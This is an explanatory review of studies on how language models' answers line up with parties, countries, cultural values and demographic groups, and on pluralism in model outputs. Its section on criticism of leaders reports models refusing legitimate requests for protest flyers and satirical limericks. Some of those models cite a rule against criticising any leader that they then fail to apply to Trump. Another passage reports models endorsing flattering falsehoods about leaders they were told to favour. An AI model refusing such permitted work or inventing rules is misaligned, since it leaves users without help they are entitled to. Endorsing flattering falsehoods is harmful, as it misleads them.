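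Which parties a model agrees with can depend on the task. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss voting questionnaire and found that they generally agreed most with parties on the left. Barmettler then asked eight leading models to vote on 48 real referendums after reading a short official summary of each. These eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

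Part of this change comes from some models' cautious tendency to vote no. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and Mistral on 40, whether the proposal came from the left or the right. The results may also have been in some models' training data, since the referendums took place between 2021 and 2026 and each prompt gave the title and date. GPT-5.4 voted with the winning side 98% of the time. A model that reproduces results from its training data could look centrist just because Die Mitte was often on the winning side.

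Differences in the task and model version probably explain much of the difference in ChatGPT's results. In the Swedish study, its texts were mostly neutral on 77 of the 107 issues, while the Post found one-sided answers to 80% of its questions. The Post limited answers to 30 words, and the Swedish researchers allowed several hundred. They also used different languages and possibly different versions of the model. IssueBench's tasks were more like the Swedish ones, but its models were more than a year older. To isolate the effect of the national center, researchers would have to give the same models the same tasks in both countries during the same month.

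### Could the leaning simply reflect the facts?

Some people object that a left-of-center score is not a bias if the evidence favors the left on the questions asked. This objection has some merit for surveys, because they mix questions of value with questions of fact. For example, whether easy access to guns contributes to gun violence is largely a factual question. If research supports one answer, a model that reports it accurately will agree more with the party whose voters believe it, and its lower agreement with the other party does not show that it is unfair.

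Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, provide the evidence most often relevant to this objection. They trained reward models to score true statements above false ones. The training data came from four collections: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, questions designed to elicit false answers, and obvious facts written by AI models. They searched these collections for political content, found it in about 2% of one and less than 1% of the others, and removed it.

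Researchers trained reward models from three sizes of the open model Pythia on each of four data collections, for 12 combinations of size and data. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements received the higher average score. Larger models usually leaned further left.

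A leaning can appear even when the training data are about facts and nobody has rated political opinions, but the result does not show that left-leaning statements are truer. If the reward models' scores tracked political truth, one would expect the largest gap on topics where the science is most settled and little or no gap where the dispute is about values. The gaps, calculated here by adding the study's overall coefficient to the one for each topic, do not follow that order.

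| Topic | Score of right-leaning statements minus left-leaning ones |
|---|---|
| Labor unions | −0.23 |
| LGBTQ+ rights | −0.12 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 |
| Immigration | −0.10 |
| Climate change | −0.07 |
| Health care | +0.02 |
| Taxation | +0.03 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 |

The gap was more than three times as large for labor unions as for climate change, and the models preferred right-leaning statements on the death penalty. School science cannot settle how strong unions should be or whether the state should execute murderers.

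Fulay and colleagues tested whether wording could explain the leaning. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contained more words like "not", a reward model could learn to penalize those words. They trained a basic model that uses only sequences of up to three words, and it reproduced the leaning for the AI-written facts but not consistently for the other three collections. Style therefore explains at most part of the result. They suggest that the base models may already have absorbed political associations in pretraining, which would fit the later finding by Christian and colleagues that reward models keep values from their base models.

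The leaning may also come from the test statements, since GPT-3.5 wrote them and may have expressed one side's views more convincingly. Its origin is still unknown. The study used reward models built on small, older language models and did not test whether an assistant trained with them would lean left.

Other results are harder to explain if the models are only reporting facts. Westwood and colleagues chose topics that mostly involve trade-offs between values, and found that Democrats also perceived a left-leaning slant. If readers had mistaken unwelcome facts for slant, mainly Republicans would probably have seen it. This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because a Democrat can recognize an argument as typical of the left and still think it is correct.

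Answers also differ between models, and between tests of the same model. Grok and its competitors gave opposing answers on gender recognition in Swedish, although they have access to much the same evidence about it. In Switzerland, the same models gave more centrist answers when voting on real proposals than when filling in a questionnaire, although the evidence about the world was the same in both tests.

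A developer that trained a model only on universally accepted aims could still produce answers that match one party's opinions. Röttger and colleagues note that models may support same-sex marriage because OpenAI wants them to "encourage fairness and kindness", not because Democrats support it. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Even under the first, the answers would express values and not only report facts, because fairness and kindness are values.

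### Age, education, income and religion

How well the answers match people's views depends on more than party. In OpinionQA, OpenAI's tuned models matched educated, wealthy and nonreligious Americans best. Newer models show smaller gaps. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025), five models wrote out percentages for the answers to OpinionQA questions. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely those percentages matched each group's real answers before the researchers applied a correction.

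| Group | Claude 3.5 | OLMo 2 7B | Average of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | 92.5 | 68.9 | 85.1 |
| Aged 65 or over | 92.1 | 62.1 | 82.7 |
| Did not finish high school | 88.8 | 69.2 | 82.4 |
| Postgraduate education | 92.2 | 64.0 | 83.4 |

**Age.** All five models matched the youngest group better than the oldest, by a gap that ranged from 0.2 points for Llama 3.2 90B to 6.8 for OLMo 2. The 2023 results showed a gap in the same direction, but it has almost closed for the stronger models.

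**Education.** Four of the five models matched the opinions of people who had not finished high school less closely than those of any other educational group. OLMo 2, the weakest model overall, matched this group best. Llama 3 70B also had a larger error for this group than for college graduates, before and after researchers trained it on survey data.

**Income.** The answers of OpenAI's early models matched the opinions of high earners more closely than those of low earners, but this pattern does not appear in that Llama model. Before the survey training, its error was 0.179 for Americans with incomes of at least $100,000 and 0.171 for those with less than $30,000.

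**Religion.** Frequent churchgoers were among the groups that every model in OpinionQA matched poorly, although OpenAI's tuned models agreed with conservatives on some questions about religion. *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026) found that models' answers to everyday ethical questions generally lacked religious content. Because not everyone expects such answers to mention religion, the researchers also asked 1,125 people from 14 religious categories how relevant it was to each question. A survey score would not detect this omission, because a model can choose the same option as a religious person without giving a religious reason.

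How closely answers match can also vary by race and sex. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), researchers asked models to answer as members of particular groups. Most models came closest to the majority answers of Asian Americans and white women.

A model can match young graduates best on average without matching them on every topic. *Machine Bias* (2025) found that models' answers to opinion polls were strongly biased on each topic, but that the bias varied randomly between topics. OpinionQA had already shown some of this inconsistency, as the group that a model matched best often changed with the subject. A model's answers may therefore match those of young graduates on the environment and those of older churchgoers on another issue, and its average score will not predict which group it will match on an untested question.

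## Which countries' values do the answers match?

To compare models' answers with opinion beyond a single country, researchers also use surveys that ask people in many countries the same questions. Models' answers have usually been closest to those of people in rich Western countries. Newer models have not clearly moved toward the views of the rest of the world, and many give more secular and individualistic answers than Western populations do.

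### The two axes of the cultural map

Since 1981, the World Values Survey has asked people in more than 100 countries about their morals and beliefs. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used its results to draw a cultural map that plots each country as a point. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten indicators the map is based on: happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, whether homosexuality is justifiable, whether abortion is justifiable, and two indexes called post-materialism and autonomy.

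The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end consider God very important, think abortion is never justifiable, and value obedience and faith above independence. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. As *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes it, people at the survival end put security first, are not very happy, are cautious about trusting others, would not sign a petition, and think homosexuality is never justifiable. Most Western democracies are in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map.

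To calculate a country's position, researchers put the indicators on a common scale, average the respondents' scores and combine the averages into two coordinates. They do the same with a model's answers. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) gives the components equal weight for both people and models, so any gap between them comes from the answers, not the scoring. Other studies use principal component analysis, which chooses the weights that spread the countries out most. Researchers then measure the straight-line distance between the model's point and the country's.

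### The first comparisons

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared an Anthropic model with people in many countries. Their collection, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question, they compared the model's probabilities for the options (P) with the shares of a country's respondents who chose them (Q). The similarity is

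1 − √(½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M))

where M is the average of P and Q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The score is 1 when the model and the country match exactly. With base-2 logarithms, it is 0 when they have no option in common.

One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.1% of Russians chose it. If these are the only two options, the similarity is about 0.55 with the United States and 0.22 with Russia. The model's answer is much closer to the Americans' answers than to the Russians', but it isn't very close to either.

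Averaged over all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Its pretraining text was mostly English, and its human raters were mainly North Americans. Durmus and colleagues did not establish which mattered more. However, changing the amount of RLHF had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched, which gives some reason to think it was the pretraining text.

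Telling the model to answer as someone from Russia made its answers most similar to Russians' overall, but it could also produce a caricature. About 31% of Russians called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable, and 42.1% called it acceptable. When answering as a Russian, the model gave "unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "acceptable" a probability of 0.5%.

Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) found in *Which Humans?* that, on psychological tests of thinking style and other cognitive tasks, models most resembled people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. The less a population was like those societies, the less the models resembled it, with a correlation of −0.70, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. The models' answers were still an outlier in the worldwide data, so a model can be quite unlike even the population it resembles most.

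*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), which Tao and colleagues extended in 2024, placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on the cultural map. Each model's position is an average over ten wordings of the prompt. All five were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

### Whether newer models are closer to the rest of the world

In 2026, The Economist gave the survey's questions to 25 leading models. Most were more secular and self-expressive than even the Western countries in the same corner of the map, according to *More biases of AI models* (2026), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True that quotes The Economist's article at length. Grok was an exception, with a high score on self-expression but more traditional values than nearly all countries.

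Part of this extreme position may come from comparing a single respondent with an average. Suppose 80% of a country's people rate the justifiability of homosexuality at 10 out of 10 and the other 20% rate it at 1. The country's average is 8.2. A model that always gives the majority's answer scores 10, which puts it beyond the country on the map even though it agrees with most people there.

The developer's nationality was a poor guide to a model's position. According to the investor Tunguz (2026), GPT-4o and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 were almost in the same place on The Economist's map, while R1 and DeepSeek's V4 Flash were at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Training text seems to matter, since Talkie, a model trained only on pre-1931 text, answered that God is extremely important and that it was very proud to be a British citizen.

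In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) repeated Tao and colleagues' test on 12 models, most of them small. Two refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, including four Chinese models, all landed in the self-expressive half.

| Model | Survival (low) to self-expression (high) | Traditional (low) to secular (high) |
|---|---|---|
| Tao and colleagues' GPT average | 3.35 | 0.50 |
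| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B (France) | 3.66 | −1.51 |
| Yi 6B (China) | 3.28 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B (China) | 3.38 | −0.60 |

Yi is 0.08 units from the earlier GPT average, closer than GPT-4o, which is 0.45 units away. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with people in both countries, and its subtitle states a similar conclusion, that American values persist in Chinese models.

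The half of the map a model falls in is more reliable than its exact coordinates. Nguyen and Ahmad rewrote the instructions in a friendly and a combative tone, and the change of tone alone moved Mistral 7B by as much as 2.41 units, about the distance between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the table. For 49 of 117 combinations of a model and a question, they found that answers varied more because of chance and wording than they did between models.

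This ratio shows that the test often cannot distinguish one model from another, but it may still distinguish a model from a country. For example, if every model rated the justifiability of abortion between 7 and 8, a little noise would hide the differences between them, but they would all still be far from a country with an average of 2.

The instructions also make the result harder to interpret, because they described the model as a human being, in some versions an "average" or "typical" one. A model that followed them perfectly should have given answers near the middle of the world's population. The tested model's position therefore partly reflects whose views it presents as typical, not only the views it would express as an assistant.

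The studies used different models, prompts and countries, so they cannot measure a precise trend. But none of these results suggests that models have become less Western, and The Economist's suggest that many models' values are now further from the rest of the world's than Western countries' values are.

### How models describe political figures

A model's answers to survey questions about God or happiness give little evidence of how it portrays actual politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) tested how 19 models portray 3,991 political figures born after 1850. Each model first described a person in response to a request such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the model was given that description and rated how its writer probably felt about the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very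 positive. The researchers repeated the test in each of the six official languages of the United Nations that a model supported. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the study in 2026, according to *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026).

The researchers labeled the figures with 61 tags for positions such as support for the European Union, then compared the average ratings for each tag. Western models were relatively favorable to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. Chinese models were especially critical of figures opposed to the Chinese government. The contrast was sharpest when the prompt language matched the developer's country. American models prompted in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favorably than Chinese models prompted in Chinese did. The Chinese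 models rated many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders more favorably.

Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favored figures with progressive views on inclusion and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favorable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralized authority. In China, Alibaba's Qwen was more favorable to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to those associated with central planning. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu aims its model at Chinese customers, while Alibaba also wants to compete abroad.

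The title goes beyond what the study measured. Buyl and colleagues compared models by developer and region but did not survey the developers' views. The models from Anthropic and OpenAI also resembled Grok more than Gemini, which fits the title poorly because neither company is known for sharing Musk's politics. Another weakness is that each model rated its own text, so a model that treats praise of a leader as normal might label a flattering description neutral. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences, because most developers disclose too little about training.

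### Whether a model favors its own country

A model can favor its home country's leader by rating that leader above other leaders, or by rating that leader higher than foreign models do. *Do language models favor their home countries?*, a 2025 audit by Chang, Weener and colleagues in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, looked for both. In March 2025, the researchers asked GPT-4o, Grok, DeepSeek and France's Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 (very unfavorable) to 5 (very favorable) on several policy areas.

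DeepSeek showed favoritism only in the second sense. It rated Xi Jinping significantly higher than the other three models did and was the only one to rate him positively overall. But it consistently rated France's Emmanuel Macron above Xi and scored Xi slightly below neutral on human rights. Among seven places and organizations, it gave its highest ratings to Taiwan and Japan, which is hard to reconcile with simple loyalty to the Chinese government.

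The other models showed little sign of home favoritism. Mistral did not rate Macron higher than its competitors did. Grok rated Ukraine's Volodymyr Zelenskyy very highly, although Musk was publicly attacking him at the time. These results fit Bladon and Bent's finding that Mistral's chat model sided with France only when prompted in French. However, they also found that Qwen favored China, which shows that some models have a stronger home preference.

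A favorable view can also affect what a model accepts as true. When Chang and colleagues assigned GPT-4o or DeepSeek a more favorable opinion of a leader, the model agreed more with flattering falsehoods, such as the claim that Vladimir Putin knelt before Xi in Moscow. The effect on agreement with hostile falsehoods was weaker and less consistent.

The DeepSeek model's written reasoning about Xi sometimes mentioned a need to avoid commenting on domestic policy. If the company trained the model to follow such a rule, the resulting bias is explicit. But a model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, so this reasoning alone does not prove that the rule exists.

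### Criticism of democratic and authoritarian leaders

Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (July 2026) reported a result that seems to contradict the evidence that the answers match Western values. The result comes from the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), which tested ten models, including one from Meta. The Oversight Board is an independent body of experts that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms.

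In March 2026, the Board asked each model in English for a protest flyer criticizing a leader or institution, and for a limerick mocking one, with targets in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities, while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States do not. On average, the models refused 34% of the requests about the first group and 14% of those about the second. The models differed widely, as the results for these eight show.

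| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The news headline is misleading because most readers would not call Chile, Japan and Taiwan "Western", and because the result concerns a model's willingness to write criticism, not its opinion of the leaders. When the Board asked for opinions, the models refused 41% of the time for both groups. When they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments and to advise against protesting the restrictive ones, often because protest there is dangerous. A model can therefore favor democracies in its answers and still be less willing to help a user criticize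 an autocrat.

Concern for users' safety may explain some of the refusals, since most models refused flyers more often than limericks. Local law does not explain all of them, because Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Some models cited a policy against criticizing any world leader, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump. The Board could not determine whether the pattern came from training text, post-training or deliberate restrictions. It tested only one language and a few prompts.

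### What the prompt language changes

Asking a question in another language often changes a model's answer, but the new answer does not reliably match the values of that language's speakers. When Durmus and colleagues asked their questions in Russian, the model's answers were still more similar to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. They found no better match with the local population when they asked in Chinese or Turkish.

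Other studies find that the language of the question has a large effect on the answers. In *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, Han and Liu asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama 260 World Values Survey questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. The answers clustered more by language than by model. Chang and colleagues found that DeepSeek rated Xi and China higher in Chinese than in English. This agrees with Waight and colleagues' evidence that state-controlled media make answers in some languages more favorable to governments.

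These findings are compatible, because a model's answers can move toward a population's and still be far from them. Suppose that Americans average 7 on a ten-point question and Russians average 3, while a model scores 8 in English and 6.5 in Russian. Switching to Russian moves the model's answer 1.5 points toward the Russian average, but leaves it 0.5 points from the American average and 3.5 from the Russian one. A study that measures the shift will report a large language effect, but one that looks only for the most similar country will report none, because that country is the United States in both languages.

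The effect of prompt language also depends on the topic. In *Clash of Languages*, researchers had each model write supporting, opposing and neutral texts about an issue, then measured where the neutral texts fell between the other two. Prompt language alone accounted for 1% of the variation, but its combination with the topic accounted for 6.4%. Language mattered most for democracy and gender and least for renewable energy. No language was consistently more conservative than the others, so developers cannot correct the effect with one adjustment per language.

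The pattern matched the cultural differences in the World Values Survey no better than chance. One reason may be that several countries can share a language. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) pairs English with the United Kingdom, Kenya and the United States, and Arabic with Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. An English prompt does not indicate which of the three populations the answer should match.

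Differences caused by a prompt's wording can also be mistaken for effects of its language. In *Clash of Languages*, 88% of the variation was between texts that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic, mostly because the prompts were worded differently. Every model also received the same translations, so an unusual translation could have shifted all the models' texts in the same direction. Researchers would need at least two independent translations of every prompt to separate the effects of wording from those of language.

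## Do the answers cover the range of opinion or only part of it?

A model's answers can be off-center, meaning their average position or most common answer differs from the population's. They can also be too narrow, leaving out views many people hold. Comparisons with parties and countries mostly test whether answers are off-center, so a model can pass them while giving almost everyone the same answer.

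### Off-center and too narrow

Suppose 50% of people support a policy, 30% want a weaker version and 20% oppose it. A model that supports the policy every time agrees with the largest group but never expresses the views of the other half. Total variation distance measures this mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the population's, which here is ½(0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2), or 0.5. This is the fraction of the model's answers that would have to change to match the population. A distance of 0 means the shares are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap.

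The chance that two randomly chosen answers match measures narrowness alone. For this population, it is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 0.38.

| Source of the answers | Support / weaker version / oppose | Distance from population | Chance that two answers match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Model that always supports | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Model with the shares reversed | 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
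| Model that guesses | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

The model with reversed shares gives answers that are off-center but vary exactly as much as the population's. The guessing model has the smallest distance of the three, so a small distance alone is weak evidence that a model represents anyone.

A model that expresses only a narrow range of opinion can still match the public's average position. If 40% of people support a policy, 20% are neutral and 40% oppose it, a model that is always neutral has the same average position as the public, but the distance between its distribution of answers and the public's is 0.8.

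### Three forms of pluralism

A developer who wants a model to reflect several views has to decide what that means in practice. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism.

Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable views together. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. In the example, every answer would describe all three positions. Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and giving each view equal space can create a false balance. One remedy is to state how much support each view has.

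Steerable pluralism means that a model adopts a view when a user asks for it, for example by writing the opponents' case. The developer has to decide which requests to refuse. Asking for the view of a broad group, such as a nationality, can also lead the model to write a stereotype.

Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as people in a reference population do. Suppose 50% of people support a policy, 30% prefer a weaker version and 20% oppose it. In 100 separate conversations, the model would support the policy about 50 times, propose the weaker version about 30 times and oppose the policy about 20 times. This is useful for simulating a survey, but it requires a reference population, and the model would repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them. It also does little for individual users, since one in five would read only the case against the policy, with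 no sign that most people disagree.

The three forms of pluralism can conflict. A model that always describes every position never picks one, so its answers can't be split among the positions in the same proportions as the public's. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that anyone who claims a model is pluralistic should specify whose judgments count, whether those of a whole population, a country or a smaller group.

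*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that ordinary assistants may already achieve some Overton pluralism, since long chat answers typically include a few perspectives. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, a test of how many perspectives an answer includes. The test extracts opinions from real online discussions, groups similar ones, and has a model check which groups the answer expresses.

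### What people in five countries preferred

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers people prefer with the answers models write. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India). Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom," and picked a favorite from four short answers to each.

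One of the four answers was an ordinary one from Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers selected the other three so that two expressed opposite values and one was balanced. For 70% of the requests, the values came from the two axes of the cultural map, which run from traditional to secular and from survival to self-expression. A secular or self-expressive choice scored 1, a balanced one 0.5, and a traditional or survival-oriented one 0. Each person's average score on an axis gave their position on it.

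In all five countries, people's scores clustered around the middle, but substantial numbers fell in each of the four corners. The countries had similar results, although the same axes clearly separate countries in the World Values Survey. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the results were similar because the requests were everyday and nonpolitical. If so, adapting such answers to a user's country would do little to match that user's preferences.

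The researchers then gave the requests to 21 models from 2024 and early 2025, 20 times each. They used GPT-4o to label whether each answer was more secular or self-expressive than the balanced answer people had seen. On the answers written for the survey, its labels matched the researchers' 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and axis. In English, the models' scores were almost all in the secular, self-expressive corner, and they matched only 41% of people's scores.

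To get that figure, the researchers found the lowest model score on each axis and counted the American participants who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional or more survival-oriented than any of the 21 models. The models' answers were therefore off-center and, as a group, covered too little of the range of American opinion.

The exact percentage depends on the scoring. The judge recorded only which side of the balanced answer a text fell on, so a slightly secular answer could score the same as a strongly secular one. The main analysis also left out every case where a participant preferred the ordinary Llama answer. Both choices may exaggerate the gap. On the other hand, the 41% includes people who were more secular than any model.

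The models leaned in a fairly consistent direction across languages. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models shifted toward traditional and survival values.

Researchers disagree about how alike models are in general. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues object that this similarity was measured against answers to unrelated requests. Two metaphors about time will be more alike than a metaphor and a recipe, whoever writes them. They found that some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but they leave open how alike models are in general. Their objection does not apply to Zhang and colleagues' study, which compared models with people on the same requests.

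Models can also differ widely on other subjects. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang, Diggans and colleagues, 2026) asked nine models how likely travelers were to choose each of 300 airports, and the models rarely agreed even on the most likely destinations. A model whose answers differ from those of other models may still give the same answer every time. In *The One-Word Census* (2026), which asked 105 models for examples of everyday categories, Claude Fable 5 gave more unusual answers than Claude Sonnet 5, but it named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs.

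### Why preference data can miss a view

Preference data can record a view only if one of the available answers expresses it. If a grieving user asks for support and every answer offers secular comfort, a religious rater has to choose a secular answer. That choice can reveal a preference for short answers or a warm tone, but not for religious comfort.

Developers usually generate the candidate answers independently, so a view that a model rarely expresses is missing from most sets. For example, if a model gives a traditional answer 4% of the time, the chance that a set of four contains at least one is 1 − 0.96⁴, or about 15%. Zhang and colleagues found that, on average, 15% of sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival-oriented one. Recruiting more raters with traditional values would not help with the 85% of sets that contain no traditional answer. Raising the temperature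 did not reliably help either, because more varied wording does not necessarily express more varied values.

The researchers used requests from the PRISM dataset to test the effect on training. GPT-4o acted as a rater who always chose the answer that most favored one kind of value, such as traditional values, and the researchers fine-tuned two Llama models on its choices. When the candidate answers were sampled independently, the fine-tuned models expressed the chosen value more strongly than the original models only about half the time, roughly what chance would produce. Using PRISM's original answers from 21 models did not solve the problem, because those models tended toward the same values.

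To get a wider range of answers, they ask one model for four answers "that represent diverse values" in a single reply. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The model can consider its earlier answers as it writes later ones, which it can't do when each answer comes from a separate request. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented one rose from 30% to 53%. After fine-tuning on these sets, the models beat their original versions about 70% to 90% of the time.

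The models could therefore write answers with other values but rarely did so by default. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the trained models, so the experiment does not show that real people with traditional values would be satisfied. The method also depends on how the model interprets diversity, and 40% of the sets still had no traditional answer.

Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. For 2,582 of the requests, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can see how people's preferences differ on a single request. In PRISM, only one person judged each set of answers.

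### Whether a model can match known shares

A model can give narrow answers even when it is told which shares to produce, so a lack of information about what people think may not be the only cause. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 separate times to choose among three options with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. It chose the first option 98% of the time. When they asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of cases.

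Raising the temperature could not correct this. Temperature divides the log-odds between two answers, and for some targets the gap between GPT-4o's two most likely answers was more than 14 nats, or odds of over a million to one. A 70/30 split has log-odds of only 0.85, so reaching it from 14 would take a temperature of about 17, and the highest available setting is 2.

Yet the same model could describe the shares accurately. Across five test cases, its separate answers averaged a distance of 0.52 from the target, compared with 0.03 when it listed many answers in one reply or stated the probabilities. On 100 OpinionQA questions, its direct estimate of Americans' answers was 0.22 away from the survey results, while the combined answers of 100 simulated Americans were 0.46 away.

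The word "cannot" in the title is therefore too strong, since the model could produce the right mixture within a single reply. But users ask in separate conversations, so a million people could ask the same value-laden question and nearly all receive the same view, even though any of them could have gotten a breakdown of opinion from the model.

This failure gets worse during post-training. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the average distance was 0.19 to 0.20 in the base versions and 0.34 to 0.54 in the tuned ones. For OLMo 2, it rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after SFT, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Extra pretraining on computer code did not increase the distance for Qwen 2.5.

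Sorensen and colleagues found a similar pattern with survey questions. They used a different measure of distance, which also runs from 0 to 1. After tuning, Llama 2 13B's distance from Americans' answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, and Gemma 7B's rose from 0.36 to 0.52.

Both comparisons may make the base models look better than they are. A program that chose evenly among the options would have an average distance of 0.18 from the targets that Jang and colleagues used to compare base and tuned models, slightly better than any of their three main base models. Much of the base models' advantage may therefore come from spreading their answers out rather than following the requested shares. The comparisons still show that tuning concentrates a model's answers.

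Fine-tuning need not narrow the range of answers. Skobelev and colleagues trained assistants on survey answers, and roughly 3,000 examples were enough to make the assistants' answers vary about as much as people's do. These results probably differ from Jang and colleagues' because of the training data. Instruction data usually contain one good answer to each request, while survey data contain many conflicting answers to the same question.

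Skobelev and colleagues also found models that were too varied, but the clear cases were in computer programming. Two Qwen models wrote programs that resembled one another less than human programmers' solutions did. On the surveys, the most varied assistant, Qwen3.5-2B, started with about the right amount of variety, but a small amount of fine-tuning made its answers much less varied. On one American survey, they matched each other up to 2.2 times as often as people's answers did. Fine-tuning on more data corrected this.

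Qwen3.5-2B varied its answers about as much as people did but gave them in the wrong proportions, like the model with reversed shares in the example. Before fine-tuning, its typical total variation distance from people's answers was at least 0.32 on every survey, as was every other model's.

### When a model speaks for a group

Steerable pluralism works only if a model can represent the group whose view a user requests. Some researchers and companies already rely on this ability when they use models in place of survey respondents. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested it in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 participants and 16 American groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four models from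 2023, including GPT-4, answered each question 100 times as a member of each group.

The researchers checked whether the models sounded more like a group's members or like outsiders imitating them. One question asked what it is like to belong to the group in American society. For each group, the researchers tested four models on six measures of similarity, making 24 comparisons. The models' answers were significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 18 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for nonbinary people and 23 for white people. When GPT-4 discussed immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. The researchers did not find this closeness to outsiders' imitations when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive.

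Wang and colleagues suggest that the problem arises because people seldom state their race or disability when they write online, so text that names a group is often about its members and not by them. Replacing the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to what Black participants wrote, though a gap remained.

When answering as members of a group, all four models also gave less varied answers than the group's own members did, on every question and nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 tended to fall into only three. When answering as nonbinary people, the models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. Human participants also described disagreements over who qualifies as nonbinary, and one used both "he" and "they". Raising GPT-4's temperature made its text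 incoherent before its answers became as varied in meaning as people's.

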